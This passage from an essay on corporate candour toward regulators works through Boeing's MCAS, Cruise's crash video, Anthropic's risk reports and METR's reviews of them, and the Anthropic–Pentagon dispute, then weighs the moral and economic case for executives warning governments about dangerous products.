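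Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the new 737 MAX with little extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. The MAX had larger engines further forward on the wings, which changed how it handled. To compensate, engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilot.

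A group inside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots needed to fly the MAX. It relied on Boeing's technical pilots to explain how the plane differed from earlier 737s. These pilots told the group that MCAS would operate only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, and in August 2016 the group provisionally agreed to training that could be done on a computer. But Boeing's engineers had extended MCAS to much lower speeds, including those typical shortly after take-off.

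Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, found this out in November 2016 while flying a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. He was right that their earlier statements were not lies. But from that day Forkner knew that the FAA group held a false belief he had helped create, and he could correct it.

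Neither man did, according to facts Boeing later admitted. In January 2017 Forkner reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from its report on training, saying the software worked far outside normal flying conditions. The final report, in July 2017, did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals that most airlines gave their pilots. MCAS then repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

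In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines. The department accused the two pilots of "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions". It also noted that other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials who judged the plane's airworthiness about the wider use of MCAS. The FAA therefore had the information, but the officials who set the training requirements did not. An AI company could make the same mistake by briefing one agency and assuming that the others will learn what it was told.

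Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of all four remaining counts of wire fraud after less than two hours. The verdict shows how hard it is to prove that one person meant to deceive when knowledge is spread across a large company. It doesn't establish whether Forkner was honest, because juries don't give reasons.

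The case against Boeing went on for another three and a half years. In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement, worth about $1.1 billion, that let Boeing avoid prosecution. O'Connor granted the department's request to dismiss the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement did not secure enough accountability. No court convicted Boeing or anyone who worked there of deceiving the FAA.

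### Cruise's video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

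Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a later investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The staff had planned to play the full video and let the officials see what had happened. But a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had dragged the woman. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended at the first impact.

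The same day, Cruise also sent a written report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, which requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated vehicles. The report described the impact but left out the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department accused the company of misrepresenting safety information and said officials had not seen the second part of the video at the meeting.

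In findings published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and a basic misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. The firm did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, though as the company's own lawyers, it had some reason to be lenient about intent. Its account is still damaging, because it means an honest plan to show officials everything left them without the most important fact.

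Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. The federal penalties were for failures in reports that Cruise had a legal duty to make, as one would expect from *Safavian*. No agency fined Cruise for the video it showed to journalists. The fines were small compared with the loss of its permits and officials' trust. The chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

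### Anthropic's August risk report

Both Boeing and Cruise left officials with a false picture of a fairly simple fact. It is harder for an AI company to be candid about an uncertain estimate. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

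Anthropic gave a private version of the report to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the wording of the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

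In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the terms of the invented briefing, the public sentence was somewhere between a misleading truth and a partial account. It gave Anthropic's best guess but omitted the company's own doubt, and the omission mattered because the guess was so close to the threshold. The two wordings differed only slightly, and nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to mislead.

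Anthropic was also frank about other bad news in the same report, including an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against biological weapons, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of a voluntary report always have to make that assumption unless someone independent has seen what the company left unpublished.

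### What the evaluator saw and others did not

METR had seen much of the rest. According to Brinsa, from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

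METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so the public got this conclusion without that evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

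If fast progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would make matters worse, which is a serious reason for the redactions. But they also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders who can't see the deleted passages can't tell which purpose each redaction serves.

The terms of the agreement reduced the damage. METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, much as the official in the invented briefing learns something from an open refusal. An earlier review of a different section of the August report had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal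 report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

At least one part of a government has been given less information than the evaluator. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and its redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She gave the same reason as before, described the material as highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

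Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have grounds for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that it could still show them to a committee in private. That argument holds unless the committee might leak the material and so help competitors, and White's letter did not claim that it would. Anthropic could reasonably worry that politicians are less able than a security agency to keep technical secrets, but it could then offer a supervised reading or a briefing for a few members. White did at least refuse openly, so the refusal misled nobody.

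Candour requires different things for evaluators, governments and the public. An evaluator needs the raw evidence, including whatever counts against the company, because its job is to check the company's conclusions. A government needs enough detail to act, which may include secrets that would be dangerous to publish and must reach only the right officials. The public does not need those secrets, but it needs an accurate summary that is honest about the uncertainty and clear about what has been left out. A company can satisfy one audience and fail another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access, but he still urged Congress to subpoena the full report and whatever else the company knew. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported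 that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

Investors have a stronger claim to candour than other members of the public, because American securities law penalises material half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions with the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. The child commits a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. The main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, though companies selling shares to the public are also liable for leaving required facts out of the registration documents.

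*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November, when the company was preparing to sell shares. In a technical report published on 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But an official who read only the first would not have learned what the company expected of its next models, which was more useful for a government to know.

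### Knowing the truth before speaking

An executive can meet every standard so far and still mislead officials if she doesn't know what her company has found. Sometimes her ignorance is accidental. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. An executive who assured an agency in those months that the filters covered every conversation would have been wrong, but she would not have been lying if nobody had told her about the gap.

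Executives can also keep themselves ignorant of facts they would rather not disclose. A manager can ask for a one-page summary and never read the test results, or make it clear that bad news is unwelcome. A company can have somebody who has never met the testers brief the government. It can also decline to run a test, and a rule that makes companies report what they find gives them a reason not to test.

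The law covers only the worst cases of avoiding knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person is as guilty as someone who knows. To be wilfully blind, a person must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who is merely careless, or who never suspected anything, meets neither condition.

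The rules for company accounts are more demanding. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the fraud at the energy company Enron, requires the chief executive of a listed American company to certify its financial reports personally. She must also certify that the company has procedures to bring important facts to her attention and that she has recently evaluated whether they work. If the company has no such procedures, her certification is false even if she sincerely believes the figures.

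An executive who wants to be candid about a model could adopt the same standard voluntarily. She would ask the people who ran the tests what worried them most, what they had not tried, and whether anyone disagreed with the summary. At Cruise, one such conversation with any of 100 people would have been enough. She would ask about the company's strongest model as well as the one on sale, and whether the testers had removed the safeguards. Engineers who change the product after a briefing would also need to know whom to tell. Boeing had already failed at this before Forkner got into the simulator.

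A candid executive would also treat staff opinion with care. Brinsa reported that in informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that model development had sped up by a factor of about 2. An executive who passed on the first figure would have frightened officials with an honest estimate of employees' own speedup, when the officials needed to know about the pace of model development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, had already cited research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

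Finally, a true account of a model goes out of date. The February report covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. By late April, when METR was reviewing it, Anthropic had already announced a much stronger model that the report did not cover. The August report covered the period to 15 July and appeared a month later. An executive who briefs an agency should therefore say which model her evidence concerns and when it dates from, and she should brief the agency again when either changes. If she learns the next week that she was wrong, as Forkner did, she may be free under *Safavian* to keep quiet, but an official still relying on what she said will be misinformed, and only she can correct that.

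## Whether executives owe governments this information

American law often leaves an executive free to say nothing about what her product can do. She may still have a moral duty to speak, one that would exist even if no legislature had ever dealt with the subject. An argument for such a duty runs as follows:

1. The executive knows that the product could gravely harm people outside the company.
2. The government can reduce the harm and cannot learn of it in time any other way.
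3. Telling the government costs less than the harm it would avert.
4. Anyone in that position ought to tell.

If all four are true, she ought to tell the government. What she knows, whether the government can help, and how serious the downsides of telling are are largely questions of fact, and the answers vary by product. The fourth, that anyone in her position ought to tell, is a moral claim. Cicero described two Stoic philosophers disagreeing about a very similar one.

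### The merchant at Rhodes

In *De Officiis*, a book on duties from 44 BC, Cicero imagines an honest merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when food there is extremely expensive. On the way he passed other grain ships heading for Rhodes, and the Rhodians don't know they are coming. If he tells them, the price will fall before he has sold anything. Cicero assumes that the merchant would speak up if he thought silence was wrong, but the merchant isn't sure that it is.

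Cicero gives one side of the question to Diogenes of Babylon, who led the Stoic school in Athens, and the other to his pupil Antipater. Diogenes argues that a seller may get the best price he can, as long as he declares any defects the law requires him to and doesn't deceive anyone. He also distinguishes silence from concealment, and says nobody has to tell other people everything that would be useful to them. For example, he says he isn't concealing the nature of the gods from Antipater by not explaining it, although the knowledge would do Antipater more good than cheap wheat.

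Antipater thinks a buyer should know every relevant fact that the seller knows. He says human beings belong by nature to one community and each person's interest is everyone's interest, so the merchant may not hide from hungry people that food is on its way. Diogenes accepts that there is such a community but asks whether anyone in it can own anything. If not, the merchant should be giving his grain away instead of selling it.

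Cicero sides with Antipater. He agrees that silence isn't always concealment, but says it is when someone wants, for his own profit, to keep others from learning something that would benefit them. American law has been closer to Diogenes, at least about prices. In 1815 a New Orleans merchant learned early that the War of 1812 was over and bought tobacco from a seller who hadn't heard. The price then jumped by 30 to 50 per cent. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) the Supreme Court said the buyer had no duty to share the news, though he could not deceive the seller.

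### From a price to a danger

Suppose the merchant had passed a pirate fleet instead of grain ships, and planned to sell his cargo and leave before the pirates arrived. Diogenes would still be right that the merchant tells no lie and needn't tell the Rhodians everything useful. But the argument about property no longer helps the merchant, because he can warn them about pirates without giving away any grain. His silence would also harm them far more than it could benefit him. In Cicero's version, the merchant gains whatever the buyers overpay, but here he would gain nothing from most of what the pirates destroy.

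Diogenes would apparently defend silence about some dangers too. In Cicero's next example, a man sells a house that he alone knows to be unhealthy, full of vermin and close to collapse. Antipater compares his silence to refusing to show a lost traveller the way, which the Athenians punished with public curses. Diogenes replies that nobody forced the buyer to buy, and that buyers can use their own judgement. Even if he is right about buyers, his argument doesn't justify silence about dangers to people who never bought anything. If an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's network, the patients will have had no chance to inspect or refuse the model.

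A duty to warn outsiders of grave danger therefore doesn't depend on Antipater's sweeping claim that sellers must share everything they know. The executive also has more reason to speak than the merchant because her company built the product, whereas he didn't send the pirates.

### How sure she has to be

The merchant saw the ships with his own eyes. An executive has test results that may not predict what will happen outside the laboratory, and sometimes she has only a suspicion. If the duty required certainty, it would almost never apply. A more sensible test weighs the harm by its likelihood. Let *p* be the probability that the product could cause the harm, *H* the size of the harm, *r* the share of it that a warning would avert, and *c* the full cost of telling. Then telling does more good than harm when

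*p × r × H > c*.

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her model would enable an attack causing $2 billion of damage, and that warning the government would prevent a fifth of that damage. The expected benefit of the warning is 0.05 × 0.2 × $2 billion, or $20 million. If the warning would cost $5 million in staff time and delayed sales, she should give it, and the same is true at any probability above 1.25 per cent.

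Nobody knows such numbers precisely, and deaths don't convert neatly into dollars. But the calculation shows why uncertainty alone doesn't excuse an executive's silence. False alarms also do harm, because officials who have heard ten of them will do less about the next warning, which lowers *r* for everyone. An executive should therefore say how confident she is and why.

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of their products, since a product that frightens governments sounds powerful to customers and investors. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text, for fear of misuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The company may well have been sincere, but outsiders had trouble telling whether it was.

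China's 2021 regulations on software flaws, the subject of Cary and Del Rosso's report *Sleight of hand* (2023), forbid people to exaggerate how severe a flaw is. Such a ban can also deter honest warnings, because someone who reports a danger early can't know how officials will later judge her words. It would be better for an executive to brief officials privately and give them her evidence. A private briefing does little to advertise her company, and officials who can rerun a test don't have to trust her description of it. The risk of hype justifies checking what companies say, but it doesn't excuse an executive with real evidence from presenting it.

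### Governments that cannot help

A warning is useful only if the recipient can do something with it. A small country may have no agency that understands AI models, and even CAISI cannot block a release. But a government that can't stop a product may still be able to patch its own systems, alert hospitals or ask the company to wait. If it can do none of these things, the executive has little reason to warn it, but may have a strong reason to warn someone else.

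The California Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, and that telling the police may not be enough. An executive's duty is likewise to the people in danger, and she tells the government because it can help protect them.

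The argument also assumes that officials can't find out in time by themselves. In a July 2026 hearing, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them like hardware, a claim that helped their side of the lawsuit, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the case, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), notes that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it. Officials can therefore learn a good deal about a model they have, but not about one the company hasn't mentioned.

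### Governments that would use the warning to attack

China's regulations show how a government can use warnings about software flaws for hacking. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in software they make or use to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery, often before a patch exists. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists this deadline. The ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and the national cyber emergency centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that the reports can then reach the centre's partners, which include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

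It is less clear how much the reports have helped Chinese hackers. Microsoft found in 2022 that groups based in China were using more zero-days, flaws for which no patch yet exists, and called the regulations a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. There is more evidence about a separate database that the Ministry of State Security runs. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found signs that the ministry was withholding critical flaws from publication so hackers could use them. Cary and Del Rosso count 151 companies that supply this database with at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. They conclude that the ministry almost certainly evaluates the flaws for use in attacks.

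A company that finds a flaw in its own software can usually fix it without the government's help. Reporting the flaw before the patch is ready gives state hackers time to exploit it, so users may be safer if the company waits. The moral argument for disclosure therefore doesn't support a duty to report unpatched flaws, although Chinese law imposes one.

Alibaba's experience shows how far the legal and moral duties can diverge. In November 2021, one of its researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that a vast number of programs use. The researcher privately told the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j and were best able to prevent harm by fixing it. According to an Atlantic Council report, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because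 the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

Fear of misuse doesn't justify silence about everything. Telling a government that a model can find a certain kind of flaw gives it much less to attack with than a list of the flaws would. An AI executive may also need the government's help more than a software company does, because her company can't patch everyone else's programs. If she leaves out details to keep them from attackers, that isn't concealment as Cicero defined it, which is keeping others ignorant for one's own profit. But she has to be honest with herself about whether she is withholding them for security or for profit.

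### What telling costs

Even well-meaning governments can lose what companies tell them. The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and in 2017 hackers published it. Other attackers soon used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. A comment in Information Security Buzz says the leak arguably set off the recent wave of ransomware, attacks in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

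The NSA's tool was a working weapon, but an executive can usually give officials a reason to act without giving them a weapon. She can describe what the model did, how often it succeeded and how much each attempt cost, and leave out the exploits. Officials can then warn people and plan their defences. If they need more evidence to check her claims, she can show it to a few of them in person.

Trade secrets call for similar care. Officials preparing for a dangerous ability rarely need to know how engineers produced it. When the secret is itself the danger, as with a method that greatly speeds up AI research, the company can ask for confidentiality before explaining it. A leak could still cost the company a great deal of money. That loss counts against disclosure, but it would have to be enormous to outweigh many deaths. A leak could also help a reckless competitor, which would endanger the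 public as well as hurt the company.

Harm to users is harder to dismiss. A government that learns of a weakness in a messaging app may use it to read dissidents' messages, and one that learns a model is dangerous may take it away from people who use it for defence, as happened to parts of the NSA with Mythos 5. These harms should be included in *c* along with the company's own losses. The harm to dissidents could easily exceed any benefit from disclosing the weakness.

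An executive makes this comparison with her own company's money at stake, so she is likely to overrate the company's immediate costs and underrate possible later harm to strangers. It may help her to imagine that another company's product threatened hers, and to ask what she would expect its executives to disclose.

### Whether the owners come first

Even if telling a government would clearly do more good than harm, some people would deny that an executive ought to do it, because the information belongs to her company. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, Friedman (1970) argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and is responsible for doing what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, if she spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's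 interests justify, she is spending other people's money on her own idea of the public good. He thought that elected governments should make such choices.

But an executive who reports a danger leaves officials to decide what society should do about it, as Friedman wanted. If she keeps quiet, she decides on the public's behalf that the risk is acceptable, and the public doesn't know there was anything to decide. Friedman also expected executives to respect ethical custom. If ordinary morality requires people to warn others of deadly danger, the owners can't ask her to ignore it. A sole owner who knew that his factory was about to poison a town would have to warn the town, and he couldn't escape that duty by hiring a manager.

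Friedman's view is more persuasive about information that officials would merely like to have. An executive has no general licence to give away her employers' secrets just because a government would find them interesting. Owners can also agree to aims beyond profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally balance profit against a stated public purpose.

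### Whether investment earns a right to silence

In *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978), the legal scholar Kronman gave a different reason for letting people keep information to themselves. Finding things out is expensive, and people will do less of it if they must give the results away. He therefore distinguished information people acquire through deliberate search from information they come across by chance. *Mistake in Contract* explains that later economists refined this distinction and would protect deliberately acquired information if it is productive, meaning that it helps create wealth rather than just transfer it. They saw no economic need to protect information found by chance.

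AI companies spend billions of dollars on their models and large additional sums on testing them, so Kronman's argument seems to favour the companies. Mythos Preview is a mixed case because Anthropic discovered its hacking skill partly by chance but paid to find out how extensive it was.

Kronman was writing, though, about bargains in which the less informed side pays too much or sells for too little. He wanted to protect the profit from trading on superior knowledge. A company makes no such profit from knowing that its model could shut down a hospital. It also has to test its models whatever the disclosure rule, because it needs to know what it is selling. Kronman similarly thought that courts could make the seller of a termite-infested house tell the buyer, partly because owners have their own reasons to inspect their houses. And a company that reports in confidence can keep using everything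 it has learned.

*Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* describes a rival theory by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele. She asked which rules people would choose if they didn't yet know whether the rules would help or hurt them. She predicted that they would choose rules that protect everyone against catastrophic losses caused by secrets. The rules would also generally require disclosure of deep secrets, whose existence the other side doesn't suspect, but not of shallow ones, which the other side knows enough to ask about. A dangerous model that nobody outside the company has heard of is a deep secret and could cause a catastrophe. Scheppele wanted to explain how judges settle private disputes, so her theory doesn't establish a duty to governments. But people who didn't know whether they would run the company or be harmed by its model would have good reason to want the company to give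 a warning.

### Who in the company must speak

Friedman also wrote that only people can have responsibilities, and in a large company it may be hard to say who is responsible. The testers may know the facts, while lawyers decide what can be shared outside the company and the chief executive sees only a summary.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem at a food company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

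The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three. It held that prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violations, and that he had failed to do so. They didn't have to show that he had taken part in the violations or known he was doing wrong. Officers also had a duty to look for violations, though a defendant could argue that he had been powerless to prevent them. The Court admitted that these demands might be onerous, but thought the public could expect them of people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect public health.

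The Court was interpreting a food-safety statute, and a moral duty shouldn't be as strict. It would be unfair to blame an executive for failing to report something she couldn't have known. But a person's power within the company is a good guide to whether she must speak. A chief executive can approve a briefing and make sure that the testers' worst findings reach her, so she remains responsible even if she delegates the matter. A tester usually has no authority to brief a government, but she can tell her superiors. If they suppress the finding, she has a stronger reason to go outside the company, though doing so is much riskier for her.

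The duty to look for problems also applies to executives who would rather not know about them. Under the reasoning in *Park*, an executive who cancels a test to avoid having anything to report has already failed in that duty.

Both the company and its officers need to act, because the company keeps the records and will still be there when the officers leave. At Boeing, knowledge of the MCAS software was so scattered that a duty on individuals alone might have left nobody clearly responsible. Sometimes a different company has the knowledge, as when Amazon reported on another company's model in 2026. An outsider with good evidence has much the same reason to report a danger as the maker does, even though the outsider didn't create it.

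### Which government to tell

If the executive's duty is to the people in danger, her company's nationality doesn't settle which government she should tell. An American model that can break into hospital networks threatens patients in Britain as much as patients in the United States. The home government does have some special claims, since it protects the company, educates many of its staff, and can usually reach the company's engineers fastest. These are reasons to tell it first, but they don't justify keeping the information from other governments.

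The law can prevent a company from telling every government what it knows. Linklaters' *US China Tech Between an IT Rock and a Hard Place* explains that American rules require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before taking part in certain disclosures of cyber flaws to Chinese state-associated bodies. A company that operates in both countries may therefore have 48 hours to tell a Chinese ministry about a flaw that American law forbids it to share without a licence.

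For flaws with no patch, the moral argument supports the American restriction, because the Chinese ministry shares its reports with bodies that may attack people. The same argument would apply to an American agency that did this. Chinese users are in danger too, and the company can protect them by releasing a patch to everyone at once. Attackers will study the patch, but by then users can install it.

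A company can't patch away an AI model's general ability to find flaws. It might tell its home government first, then other governments with agencies that can use the warning for defence, and finally give the public an outline. It should base the order on who can protect people, and they may not be its biggest customers. If the home government classifies the information, an executive who tells anyone else may go to prison, and few people would say she must take that risk except to prevent an imminent disaster.

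### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company may also distrust its own government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

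Anthropic refused to allow the uses of Claude that the Pentagon wanted, but it explained why and told the Pentagon about the model's limits. According to Judge Lin's ruling, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails with the Pentagon's Emil Michael between December 2025 and March 2026. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He said in January that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

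On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused again. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. Yet Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos, a model it announced on 7 April, before letting anyone outside the company use it. Anthropic had commercial reasons for the briefings, since it had just lost a large customer and had something officials wanted, but they still gave officials early notice of a dangerous ability during a bitter dispute.

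The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's conduct. In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a similar designation under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the majority's finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would.

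The case against Anthropic's restrictions is serious. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The appeals majority likewise wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks. If Thayer and the majority are right, the officials who make these decisions need to know what the product can and cannot do, which gives the company more reason to tell them.

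Even if Anthropic was right to distrust the Pentagon's purposes, it had good reason to explain Claude's limits. Warning officials that a model makes mistakes in lethal operations protects the people those mistakes would kill, whatever the officials intend. A company that refuses to supply a product for some purpose may still owe the government the facts about that product.

Mythos is a harder case because a government that learns what the model can do may want to use it for attacks. The NSA, for example, protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones. A company with doubts about such an agency could brief a civilian one first, describe the model's abilities without supplying exploits, and negotiate access separately. The company's doubts would justify complete silence only if the information alone were likely to cause more harm in the government's hands than it would prevent.

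Governments can also discourage candour. If other executives conclude from Anthropic's experience that explaining a model's limits gets a company blacklisted, they will be less willing to explain them. Lin's reading of events should worry them more than the appeals court's, because speaking to officials who punish criticism is riskier than arguing about a contract.

### The duty that survives

An executive ought to tell a government what her product can do if she has good evidence that it could gravely harm people outside the company, if that government is able and likely to protect them, and if it would not otherwise find out in time. She should speak early enough for the warning to be useful, include her evidence and her doubts, and hold back details that would help attackers more than defenders. Lost profits or disagreement with the government's other policies will rarely excuse her for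 staying silent.

This duty does not cover information that is merely useful to officials, such as how far a company is ahead of its foreign competitors. It does not require an executive to report a flaw that her company can fix before anyone exploits it, or to brief an agency that would probably use the report to attack people. Vague unease does not create a duty to report, though it may be a reason to run more tests. The duty also does not require a company to hand over a model or let the government use it however it likes.

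The use of AI to speed up research is a borderline case, because a company that finds its models are doubling the pace of its work has not identified a particular attack or victim. People who think rapid progress could end in catastrophe will say that the company's executives must tell the government at once, while those who expect the progress to be safe will consider the same figures an ordinary trade secret.

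## When inviting disclosure works and when requiring it works

Executives don't always warn a government when they should, so a government that wants to know what products can do must choose between inviting companies to tell it and requiring them to. Economists have studied the same choice since about 1980, mostly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. In some of their models, sellers disclose nearly everything when invited to, and in others, requiring disclosure leaves everyone knowing less.

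### How silence gives a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even when it is low.

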